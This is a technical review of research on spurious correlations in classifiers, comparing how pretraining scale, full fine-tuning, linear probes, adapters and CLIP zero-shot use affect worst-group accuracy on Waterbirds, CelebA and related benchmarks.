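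To measure reliance on the background more directly, the researchers pasted each bird onto both a water and a land background and counted how often a correct answer stayed the same. For the largest transformer, this happened 93.9% of the time after pretraining on ImageNet-21k and 71.9% after ImageNet-1k. For the largest ResNet, the figures were 92.9% and 77.8%. They used 11,788 pairs, the same as the number of images in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets combined, so the networks had probably trained on about 40% of the birds. That may inflate all the scores, but it applies to both kinds of pretraining.

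The benefit of pretraining depended on having some minority images. Ghosal and colleagues removed up to 90% of the 56 waterbirds on land from the fine-tuning data, leaving about five. Worst-group accuracy fell for both networks they tested, even though both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The ResNet fell close to chance, while the transformer declined less steeply. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining helps a network generalise from the few examples where the shortcut fails.

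They also tracked the middle-sized transformer during fine-tuning. Its average test accuracy stopped rising after about 30 passes over the data, but its accuracy on minority images kept improving until about 50. If full fine-tuning were steadily degrading the bird features, one would expect accuracy on the minority groups to fall with longer training.

### Linear heads on frozen features

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, froze the pretrained network and trained only a linear head on the ordinary, unbalanced Waterbirds training set. They used networks pretrained on ImageNet and others pretrained on SWAG, a larger collection of images with hashtags as labels. Some of the SWAG networks had also been fully fine-tuned on ImageNet. The networks tested included members of RegNetY, a family of convolutional networks.

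| Worst-group accuracy, frozen network | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 82.1% | 90.1% |
| RegNetY 16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY 32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| RegNetY 128GF | – | 84.4% | 87.4% |

Network size and pretraining data interact here much as they did under full fine-tuning. With ImageNet pretraining alone, accuracy hardly depends on size above the smallest networks, and ResNet-152 (67.1%) is slightly worse than ResNet-50 (69.7%). With SWAG pretraining, larger networks are consistently more accurate. As in LaBonte and colleagues' last-layer experiments, feature distortion cannot explain why accuracy doesn't improve with size in the larger ImageNet networks.

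Full fine-tuning on ImageNet made all the SWAG networks better frozen feature extractors for Waterbirds, by about 8 points for the two largest transformers and 2 to 3 points for the others. Full fine-tuning can therefore improve a large model's features for a later task, but ImageNet is a broad dataset with many birds, which makes this a much easier case than fine-tuning on a narrow dataset with a built-in shortcut.

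The two papers' Waterbirds results look like this side by side:

| Network and pretraining | Full fine-tuning | Linear head, frozen features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k | 44.6% | 65.3% |
| ViT-B/16, larger dataset | 89.3% | 74.9% or 77.8% |
| Best result with any network | 89.3% | 90.1% |

With ViT-B/16, the linear head is ahead after the smaller pretraining and full fine-tuning is ahead after the larger one. This is the reverse of what one would expect if full fine-tuning cancelled the benefits of scale. But the papers differ in much more than the adaptation method:

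- The larger datasets are ImageNet-21k for full fine-tuning and SWAG for the linear heads, and ImageNet-21k has labelled classes for many of the birds in the test.
- The ImageNet-1k transformers come from different pretraining recipes, and the ResNet-50s are different versions of the design.
- Ghosal and colleagues enlarged the images to 384 pixels a side for the transformers. Mehta and colleagues don't give an image size.
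- Mehta and colleagues chose among nine combinations of learning rate and weight penalty by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels on validation images. Ghosal and colleagues report one recipe for each kind of network.
- The linear heads trained for 20 passes over the data, while ViT-B/16 trained for 2,000 steps of 512 images, or more than 200 passes.

Mehta and colleagues quote a more closely matched result from earlier work, for a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 69.7% for their frozen ResNet-50. This 2.9-point difference means little, because the fine-tuning recipe alone can change worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by far more.

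The average accuracies in that comparison, 97.3% for the fine-tuned network and 85.1% for the frozen one, use different formulas. Mehta and colleagues count all test images equally. Waterbirds on land make up 642 of the 5,794 test images, so a network that classifies 72.6% of them correctly can get at most 97.0% of all test images right, even with no other errors. The 97.3% must therefore be the weighted average that Sagawa and colleagues use. Much of the apparent 12-point loss from freezing the network may come from the difference in formulas.

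### New heads before and after fine-tuning

Izmailov and colleagues removed most of these differences by testing the same networks before and after full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on FMoW (satellite images) and chest X-rays. They then fitted new heads to balanced data (DFR), using both the fine-tuned features and the pretrained features, which were learned without the task's training set.

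Full fine-tuning helped much less on Waterbirds after pretraining on ImageNet-22k than after pretraining on the smaller ImageNet. With the larger dataset, a ConvNeXt Large, a recent convolutional network, scored 94% with a new head before fine-tuning and 94.3% after it. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet gained 4.7 points. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning, especially after large-scale pretraining.

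On CelebA, the largest ConvNeXt reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy without fine-tuning, while the best fine-tuned network reached 92.2%. Text models gained far more from fine-tuning. On MultiNLI, it raised the new head's worst-group accuracy from 37.4% to 73.8% for BERT-Base and from 61.8% to 84.8% for DeBERTa-Large, a stronger language model. It also improved prediction of the negation words from the features, from 69.9% to 83.6% for BERT-Base but only from 66.4% to 68.3% for DeBERTa-Large. Full fine-tuning can therefore strengthen both the shortcut and the core feature.

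The highest scores came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-22k.

| Dataset | Network | Worst-group accuracy with a new head |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large | 97.2% |
| CelebA | ConvNeXt Large | 92.2% |
| FMoW | ConvNeXt Small | 50.6% |

The ConvNeXt Large in this table had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k before the researchers fully fine-tuned it on the task. On Waterbirds, it scored 88.9% with its original head. Retraining the head removed three quarters of its errors on the worst group, so the fine-tuned features were very good and the original head caused most of those errors. This is strong evidence that full fine-tuning does not necessarily ruin a large pretrained model's features, at least on a benchmark this close to the pretraining data.

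The FMoW score should be interpreted differently because its groups are world regions rather than combinations of label and shortcut. The new head was also trained on validation images as recent as the test images, rather than on the older training set. The best public leaderboard entry, which scored 47.6%, did not necessarily have that advantage.

On every image dataset except the chest X-rays, the networks' average accuracy was strongly and linearly correlated with their worst-group accuracy with a new head. The correlation was much weaker with the original heads. On Waterbirds, many networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% despite different average accuracies. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy with the original head, at 51%, and an average accuracy of 95.45%, although the largest ConvNeXt had a higher average of 96.2%. Average accuracy therefore seems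 to be a good measure of how well a network encodes the core feature, but a poor measure of how its head uses that feature.

This relation held for both transformers and convolutional networks. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, reached 88.9%, nearly equal to the 89.3% from Ghosal and colleagues' best transformer, so that result probably didn't require a transformer. Izmailov and colleagues caution that their default settings suited some transformers badly, so their results would understate what those networks can do.

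They also compared supervised pretraining with three *self-supervised* methods (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins), which learn from images without labels. All the pretrained models were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1k images. Supervised pretraining did best across the four image datasets, but the self-supervised methods came close. On FMoW, as on Waterbirds, starting from random weights did much worse. Pretraining evidently does not need labels to produce useful features, and the high Waterbirds scores of DINOv2 in *$A^2$* also support this.

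### Extrapolation and bias

The gains on Waterbirds seem to conflict with Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, who argue that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but does not correct a bias in the fine-tuning data. Their argument starts from logistic regression with weights $w$, inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$. The loss and its gradient are

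$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\right), \qquad \nabla L(w) = -\sum_i \frac{y_i}{1 + e^{y_i w^\top x_i}}\, x_i .$$

The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent can change $w$ only within the space $W$ that those inputs span. If the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, training ends at

$$\hat w = w^\ast + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}} .$$

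The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the initial weights outside the span of that data, and pretraining has an effect only through this term.

For example, suppose the bird matches the recorded label in 90% of images and the background matches it in 95%, independently within each class. The best weights are $\log 9 = 2.20$ for the bird and $\log 19 = 2.94$ for the background. Gradient descent reaches these weights even if it starts from a pretrained model with all the weight on the bird. A landbird on water then scores $-2.20 + 2.94 = 0.74$ and is misclassified as a waterbird. A third input that is zero in every training image, such as a cue that appears only at night, keeps its pretrained weight.

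Unlike the two-layer network of Kumar and colleagues, this model has no separate features to distort. Full fine-tuning preserves everything the model learned in pretraining about unseen directions, but the model still learns the shortcut, so preserving pretrained knowledge better would not help.

To test the idea on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured *effective robustness*. They plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on ordinary data for models trained from scratch, fit a line (after rescaling both accuracies), and measured how far above it a pretrained model lies. They distinguished *in-support* shifts, where every test input could reasonably have come from the training distribution but the proportions may differ, from *out-of-support* shifts, where some inputs could not have come from it.

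The experiment closest to a shortcut benchmark adds a colour tint to ImageNet photographs. The tint is correlated with the label in training but not in the shifted test. A second in-support test changes how common the classes are. The out-of-support tests add random tints absent from training or turn the photographs upside down. The researchers fine-tuned two vision transformers, CLIP and AugReg, using full fine-tuning, LP-FT, and full fine-tuning from a head built from text descriptions of the classes.

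Effective robustness was close to zero on both in-support shifts and substantial on both out-of-support shifts. It also stayed near zero when the researchers varied the strength of the bias. Even LP-FT did not make the models robust to the misleading tint.

Results on natural images were similar. Among sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, 55 pretrained models had higher effective robustness on images that a classifier could tell apart from ImageNet photographs than on images that resembled them. On ImageNetV2, a new set of similar photographs, none of the 55 had effective robustness above 1.80%, although the largest had a billion weights and was trained on two billion image-text pairs.

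Part of the conflict with the Waterbirds results comes from the use of effective robustness as the measure. Suppose that models trained from scratch with 90% average accuracy get 60% on the worst group, and those with 95% get 75%. A pretrained model with 95% average accuracy and 75% on the worst group is 15 points better on the worst group than the weaker models, but its effective robustness is zero because it only matches models trained from scratch with the same average accuracy. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, ImageNet-21k raised the largest transformer's average accuracy from 85.9% to 96.8%, so this increase might account for some of its gain on the worst group.

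The theorem also treats the inputs as fixed, whereas pretraining a deep network can give the head a more reliable bird feature. If that feature predicted every label perfectly, the logistic loss would have no minimum and the theorem would not apply. With only 56 waterbirds on land, the training data leave much about that group undetermined. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count better generalisation from a few counterexamples as extrapolation, so their rule is compatible with the gains on Waterbirds but also harder to refute. Their conclusion that larger models and more pretraining data cannot overcome dataset bias seems too strong for Waterbirds, but it fits the much smaller gains on CelebA.

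Their own CelebA experiment supports that reading. A CLIP model fully fine-tuned on the whole dataset to recognise blond hair had very little effective robustness. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on 64 images, made up of 32 photographs of women and edited copies with the hair changed to the opposite class. This gave high accuracy and effective robustness, even though the training set contained no men. Models trained from scratch on such edited images needed many more of them to reach comparable accuracy. Pretraining let the model apply to men what it had learned from images of women, and the edited pairs removed the correlation between gender and hair colour.

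On FMoW, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with last-layer retraining. Each method alone raised effective robustness, and combining them raised it further. The two methods corrected errors on largely different test images, as expected if pretraining helps with the newer photographs and the balanced last layer helps with neglected regions.

### Biases inherited from pretraining

The shortcuts discussed so far came from the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied shortcuts learned in pretraining. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify gender in CelebA and three control networks to recognise hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fully fine-tuned each network on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false-positive rate, the share of people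 without an attribute whom the model labels as having it.

The network pretrained on gender ended up more biased than the most biased control for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags, but not for seven other attributes. The network was more likely to inherit bias when gender predicted the attribute well and when the attribute was hard to see compared with gender. The inherited bias faded with more fine-tuning data, and the difference between the pretrained networks disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

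Small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected much of the bias. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a network pretrained with MoCo had a false-positive rate 46 points higher for men than for women. Raising the women's share to 30%, while keeping the total at 1,024 images, reduced the difference to 27 points. The network's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people with eye bags above people without, stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the difference fell to 5 points and AUC to 0.85. Reweighting the existing images instead of collecting new ones worked less well, leaving a difference of 17 points at 40%.

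In a separate test on household objects from around the world, the composition of the fine-tuning data mattered more than the choice of pretraining data. With 128 fine-tuning images, 10% of them from the target collection, a network pretrained on geographically diverse photographs reached 13.1% accuracy and one pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4%. When that share rose to 20%, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%.

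In these experiments, full fine-tuning overwrites the pretrained shortcut. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that freezing layers explains why Salman and colleagues had earlier found biases that survived even when the fine-tuning data lacked them. A method that changes the pretrained features little can preserve bad features as well as good ones.

Full fine-tuning does not remove a shortcut that also works on the new data. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) finds shortcuts by comparing a classifier's weights with the embeddings of words, after discarding words that are relevant to any of the classes. The method needs no images in which the shortcut fails. The shortcuts it found persisted under full fine-tuning and carried over to several recent pretrained networks, lowering accuracy on tested ImageNet classes by up to 95%. Their presence in different networks suggests that many of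 them come from the labelled data the classifiers share.

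## CLIP under zero-shot use, probes, adapters and full fine-tuning

The comparisons of pretraining data often also changed the network and the adaptation method. CLIP makes it easier to hold the model fixed, because researchers have used the same few CLIP networks zero-shot and with linear probes, adapters and tuned prompts.

### Contrastive pretraining and zero-shot classification

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, give its training set as over 400 million captioned images from the web. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers rescaled to length 1. For a batch of $N$ images with embeddings $u_j$ and captions with embeddings $v_j$, pretraining minimizes

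$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_j^\top v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_j^\top v_k/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_j^\top v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_k^\top v_j/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term falls when an image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second term does the same for each caption, comparing it with the images in the batch. The constant $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in distance.

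*Zero-shot* CLIP compares an image's embedding with the text embedding of a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the closest class. The text encoder supplies the classification head, so the model needs no training on the task. If zero-shot CLIP relies on the background, it must have learned to do so in pretraining.

### Asking for the bird and asking for the background

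In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) prompted the same models to predict the label and the shortcut. They used CLIP ViT-L/14 for images and the large language model Llama-2 for text. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Asked for the label | Asked for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 59.38% (91.97%) | 90.55% (96.33%) |
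| CelebA | 77.69% (81.11%) | 95.01% (99.15%) |
| CivilComments | 59.25% (85.75%) | 86.73% (92.70%) |
| MultiNLI | 76.54% (84.79%) | 92.37% (96.19%) |

Their CelebA task reverses the usual one, with gender as the label and hair colour as the shortcut, so these CelebA figures aren't comparable with the others in this report.

Part of the difference between the two columns is probably due to task difficulty. Telling water from forest is easier than telling a waterbird from a landbird, and spotting the word "never" is easier than judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

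Telling the model to ignore the shortcut raised worst-group accuracy by 2.0 points on Waterbirds, 1.4 on MultiNLI and 9.0 on CelebA, but lowered it by 6.4 on CivilComments. Setlur and colleagues conclude that such instructions don't substantively help, which seems right in general but understates the gain on CelebA.

Zero-shot results depend heavily on the experimental setup. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 25.7% for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, less than half of Setlur and colleagues' figure. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the gap. The two networks may also have had different weights, because Setlur and colleagues also used CLIP models with other pretraining data.

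A low score on the worst group can also have more than one cause. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, give zero-shot accuracy for all four groups:

| Group | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 (336-pixel images) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
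| Waterbirds on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |

The ResNet-50 does badly on both kinds of bird when the background is wrong, as one would expect if it used the background as a shortcut. The larger network also does worse on the wrong background, but it misclassifies nearly half of the waterbirds even on water. It is biased towards "landbird" on both backgrounds, and adding a constant to the "waterbird" score would correct some of that bias.

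### Scale helps the features more than the zero-shot head

Setlur and colleagues repeated the zero-shot tests with three sizes of CLIP vision transformer, with different pretraining datasets, and with eight sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. As the models and datasets grew, the robustness gap shrank for the shortcut question but stayed the same or widened for the label question.

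They then trained linear probes with group DRO on the frozen CLIP features. Average and worst-group accuracy rose with pretraining scale on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Larger pretraining therefore produced features that let a suitable head recognise the bird more reliably, but the zero-shot head's accuracy became no more even across groups. Feature distortion can't explain this, because the pretrained weights never changed.

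The result has two limitations. Setlur and colleagues plot the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, and if that gap stays constant while average accuracy rises, the worst group still improves. The CLIP series is also short, and its two smaller models (ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16) differ mainly in how finely they divide the image.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) also supports the distinction between features and use. It identified ten components in each network that were associated with location but not with birds, and replaced their output with its average over Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly for every model, without any training. The information about the bird was already there, and removing some of the information about the background let the existing classifier use it.

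### Why pretraining might tie the bird to the background

Setlur and colleagues offer a theory of how contrastive pretraining produces this behaviour. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the background $c$ equals $y$ with probability $p$. Each image contains a noisy measurement of the bird, $x_r$, which is $y$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$; an exact measurement of the background, $x_c = c$; and some irrelevant noise. Each caption names either the bird or the background, but not both.

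When $p = 0.95$, images captioned "waterbird" average 1 on the bird measurement and 0.9 on the background, while images captioned "water" average 0.9 and 1. The two sets are almost the same, so the text encoder learns the same embedding for both captions. The zero-shot classifiers for bird and background are then identical, so they can't both be right on minority images.

The image encoder decides which of them wins. It gives more weight to the less noisy measurement, and with $\sigma^2 = 1$ the solution of Setlur and colleagues is proportional to about

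$$0.5\,x_r + x_c.$$

A landbird on water scores $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$ on average, which counts as "waterbird". With noise included, the classifier mislabels 84% of such birds. If its output were used to label the background instead, the same 84% would be correct. More pretraining data wouldn't help, because this classifier is already the solution for unlimited data.

The theory explains how a model can answer one question well and the other badly, but it overstates how thoroughly CLIP's image encoder mixes bird and background. It predicts that a linear head can hardly separate the two, yet a head trained on real CLIP features with group DRO reaches 93.23% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Real captions often mention both an object and its surroundings, and training on a caption such as "a duck in a forest" favors encoding the two separately. The theory also assumes that web images contain the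 same correlation as the task.

### Ordinary probes use the shortcut

The probes above that did well were trained with group labels and a loss aimed at the worst group. Ordinary training on the same frozen CLIP features gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.71% on Waterbirds, 22.5 points lower. On Setlur and colleagues' version of CelebA, the ordinary probe reached 54.84%, compared with 90.79% for group DRO and 77.69% for zero-shot CLIP, so training a head on biased data gave lower worst-group accuracy than no training at all.

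Zhang and Ré found even larger losses on the usual CelebA task. They tested 11 pretrained models on nine benchmarks. Their *adapter* is a small two-layer network that transforms the encoder's final image embedding, unlike the adapters of Houlsby and colleagues, which sit inside the encoder's layers. The table gives worst-group accuracy for two of the CLIP models.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
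|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6% | 25.7% | 74.0% | 62.1% |
| Linear probe | 7.9% | 65.9% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8% | 78.4% | 36.1% | 36.7% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 86.9% | 90.0% | 84.6% |

On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 probe had an average accuracy of 93.5% but a worst-group accuracy of 7.9%, close to that of a classifier that used only the background. This worst-group accuracy is unusually low. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports worst-group accuracies between 56.8% and 66.5% for ordinary probes on four other CLIP networks.

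The probe did not cause this harm when the training data were balanced. On Living-17, where the groups are kinds of animal with about the same number of examples each, it raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 6.0% to 53.3%. Zhang and Ré also report a zero-shot gap of 80.7 points between average and worst-group accuracy on Living-17. This gap comes from the prompts failing to distinguish some kinds of animal, rather than from a shortcut. The same network's gap on Waterbirds was 55.6 points.

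If ordinary probes fail because they lack group labels, CLIP can supply some. Setlur and colleagues used CLIP to label the background of each training image, then trained a linear head with group DRO on those labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.05%, 2.2 points below the result with true labels. The method relies on CLIP's ability to recognise the background shortcut, which hurts its zero-shot performance.

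They tried the same approach on chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the shortcut was a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the collapse. GPT-4V, a model that takes both images and text, marked the drains in 2,400 X-rays. An ordinary probe on frozen medical features scored 51.79% on the worst group, and training with GPT-4V's group labels raised this to 68.55%. GPT-4V's labels contain mistakes, so both figures are approximate.

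For their text tasks, Setlur and colleagues trained the heads on a RoBERTa encoder that they had fine-tuned on the task, so the results are weak evidence about probes on Llama-2 or Pythia. On CivilComments, the ordinary head reached 61.35% and group DRO reached 80.21% on the same fine-tuned features, a difference similar to the effect of last-layer retraining.

### Contrastive adapters

Zhang and Ré's adapter has a hidden layer of 128 units for CLIP embeddings of around a thousand numbers:

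$$f(u) = W_2^\top\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1^\top u).$$

It then classifies $f(u)$ by its closeness to the class text embeddings, as in zero-shot use. An ordinary adapter is trained with cross-entropy, which compares each image only with the class embeddings. The embeddings of waterbirds on land and on water may start far apart, and this loss does not directly pull them together. Most training images also come from the majority groups, so the loss can become small while the minority-group embeddings stay where they were.

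Zhang and Ré checked this by measuring the similarity between embeddings of same-class images from different groups. Across CLIP models, higher similarity correlated with higher worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, ordinary adapter training sometimes failed to increase the similarity, and in those cases the adapters performed poorly.

Their *contrastive adapter* uses the mistakes of zero-shot CLIP to find images that should move:

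1. Compute the embeddings of all training images once, and classify them zero-shot.
2. Choose an anchor $u$ that zero-shot CLIP gets wrong.
3. Choose positives $P$ from the same class that it gets right, and negatives $M$ from other classes that lie closest to the anchor.
4. Train the adapter to move the anchor towards the positives and away from the negatives, with the loss

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{q\in P}\log\frac{e^{f(u)^\top f(q)/\tau}}{e^{f(u)^\top f(q)/\tau}+\sum_{m\in M}e^{f(u)^\top f(m)/\tau}},$$

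where $f$ now gives embeddings of length 1. They add an ordinary cross-entropy loss in which the wrongly and rightly classified images appear equally often. The method needs no group labels for training, though Zhang and Ré used them on the validation set to choose settings.

Contrastive adapters raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot use on all nine benchmarks. When trained on 100 Waterbirds images, only one of them from the smallest group, the adapter still beat zero-shot CLIP by 20.8 points.

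Zhang and Ré also varied the training while keeping the adapter and the frozen ResNet-50 the same, so the comparison shows what the loss and the sampling contribute.

| Adapter training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8% | 36.1% | 70.7% |
| New sampling only | 56.3% | 84.5% | 58.7% |
| Contrastive loss only | 75.2% | 51.4% | 67.4% |
| Both | 83.7% | 90.0% | 62.0% |

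On CelebA, most of the gain came from training the adapter on more of the images that zero-shot CLIP gets wrong. On Waterbirds, this alone hurt slightly, and the contrastive loss mattered more. On Living-17, where the training groups are balanced, both changes lowered worst-group accuracy. The method corrects for skewed data and can be a poor choice when the data aren't skewed.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

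Zero-shot mistakes roughly indicate which examples belong to minority groups. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* trains a classifier whose mistakes identify these examples better, then uses those mistakes to train a linear head. It leaves CLIP frozen and needs no group labels for training.

**Project.** Let the rows of $Z$ be the text embeddings of the class names. The matrix

$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$$

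removes from an image embedding everything that lies along those text embeddings. A linear classifier trained on what remains has lost much of the information about the bird and must rely more on the background. The images it misclassifies become the suspected minority. On Waterbirds with a CLIP ResNet-50, this step found 80.4% of the 56 waterbirds on land, and they made up 44.3% of the images it picked out. Zero-shot mistakes found 46.4% of them, with a precision of 15.6%.

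Splitting each of the two classes into a suspected majority and minority gives four groups. A second linear probe, trained on the complete embeddings, learns to predict the group $g$. During training only, the loss adds $\tau \log \beta_g$ to each group's score, where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\tau$ is now a setting close to 1. With the true groups of Waterbirds and $\tau = 1$, this would raise the score for landbirds on land by $\log(3{,}498/56) = 4.1$ relative to waterbirds on land. Because the offset accounts for how common each group is, the learned weights don't have to.

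**Aggregate.** The final head adds up the weight vectors of the groups in each class. Suppose the score for waterbirds on water has learned "bird plus background" and the score for waterbirds on land "bird minus background". Their sum is twice "bird", and the background cancels. (The paper derives this sum as the optimal classifier for the average error over groups. Strictly, that optimum adds the groups' rescaled probabilities, which are exponentials of the scores, so adding the scores is an approximation.)

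The paper states that the method trains less than 0.01% of the model's weights. For the ResNet-50, its own count of 4,096 out of 25.6 million comes to 0.016%, still a tiny share. The worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were:

| CLIP network | Zero-shot | Ordinary probe | *Project-Probe-Aggregate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.2% | 7.9% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 33.6% | 62.9% | 83.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.0% | 56.8% | 83.5% |
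| ViT-B/16 | 34.0% | 66.5% | 84.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 26.5% | 65.9% | 87.2% |

Among the vision transformers, the new heads perform slightly better on larger models, but zero-shot accuracy is lower. This agrees with Setlur and colleagues' results with group DRO, although the new heads were trained without group labels.

The paper applied the same procedure to three parameter-efficient methods. CoOp, a form of prompt tuning, replaces "a photo of a" with 16 trainable vectors. The adapters transform both the image and the text embeddings. In MetaShift, the third dataset, the task is to classify images as cats or dogs, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the shortcut. All results are worst-group accuracies for the CLIP ResNet-50.

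| Method and training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ordinary | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| Prompt tuning, ordinary | 61.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% |
| Adapter, ordinary | 61.4% | 60.6% | 84.6% |
| Linear probe, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Prompt tuning, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 83.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| Adapter, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 78.2% | 91.5% | 87.7% |

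Under ordinary training, the best and worst methods differ by 54 points on Waterbirds and 49 on CelebA. Under the new procedure, the gaps shrink to 6.1 and 1.5 points. As in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, the linear probe does worst under ordinary training, coming last or tying for last on every dataset. This may be because it learns its head from the biased data, whereas prompt tuning and adapters start from the text encoder's representations of the classes. On CelebA, Zhang and Ré raised the ResNet-50 probe from 11.9% to 85.6% by combining it with the zero-shot classifier.

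In an ablation of the linear probe, the full method scored 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA. Predicting suspected groups without the offset gave 54.4% and 29.4%, while using the offset without the projection gave 81.6% and 70.0%. Replacing the suspected groups with true group labels gave 86.8% and 91.5%, only slightly better than the full method.

### Changing the loss with the encoders frozen

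Yang and colleagues froze both encoders and tested different losses on a slightly larger set of weights, the projection layers that map each encoder's output into the shared embedding space. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Training of the projection layers | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 44.9% (90.8%) | 34.0% (88.5%) |
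| ERM | 54.4% (93.5%) | 58.1% (96.8%) |
| CLIP's own loss | 77.1% (81.3%) | 89.7% (97.2%) |
| Group DRO | 73.7% (83.3%) | 90.8% (94.1%) |
| CLIP's loss with terms against the shortcut | 77.5% (84.7%) | 89.7% (97.1%) |

Fine-tuning the ViT with CLIP's contrastive loss, using class names as captions, raised worst-group accuracy by 31.6 points over ERM without using group labels in training. Yang and colleagues' own method adds terms that push apart text embeddings for different classes and backgrounds, but these barely improved worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues stopped every run at its best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so they still needed group labels for validation.

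Class balance may account for some of the gain. If a batch contains $n_1$ waterbirds and $n_2$ landbirds, the caption for each class appears that many times. For an image of class $y$ with class scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the first half of the CLIP loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{n_1e^{s_1}+n_2e^{s_2}} = \log n_y - \log\frac{n_y e^{s_y}}{n_1e^{s_1}+n_2e^{s_2}}.$$

The last term is ordinary cross-entropy with $\log n_1$ and $\log n_2$ added to the scores. This is the offset from *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, applied to classes instead of groups. CLIP's loss therefore corrects for class imbalance automatically when the captions are class names, whereas ERM does not. Yang and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the 80 wordings they used for the captions.

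Higher worst-group accuracy did not always mean more attention to the bird. Yang and colleagues made heatmaps of the regions behind each prediction and scored their overlap with the bird from 0 to 1. For the ResNet-50's worst group, training with CLIP's loss lowered the score from 0.479 to 0.128, although accuracy rose from 44.9% to 77.1%. With the extra terms, the score was 0.499 at about the same accuracy. Heatmaps are a crude measure, but these suggest that two models with equal worst-group accuracy can rely on different parts of the image.

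You et al. also worked with frozen encoders. Their method, which needs no group labels for training, collects the training images that an ordinarily trained projection head gets wrong, then retrains the head to move those images towards the centre of their class. With a ViT, it reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 57.9% for ERM and 89.7% for last-layer retraining with group labels. On CelebA, the figures were 84.8%, 23.3% and 85.6% respectively. The frozen encoder clearly captured the information needed to classify the worst groups better than ERM did.

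### Full fine-tuning

None of these CLIP results involves updating the whole model. Yang and colleagues mention that freezing both encoders gave better average and worst-group accuracy in preliminary experiments on all their datasets. This fits the claim that full fine-tuning does damage, but they give no figures, and the result could depend on the learning rate or the loss.

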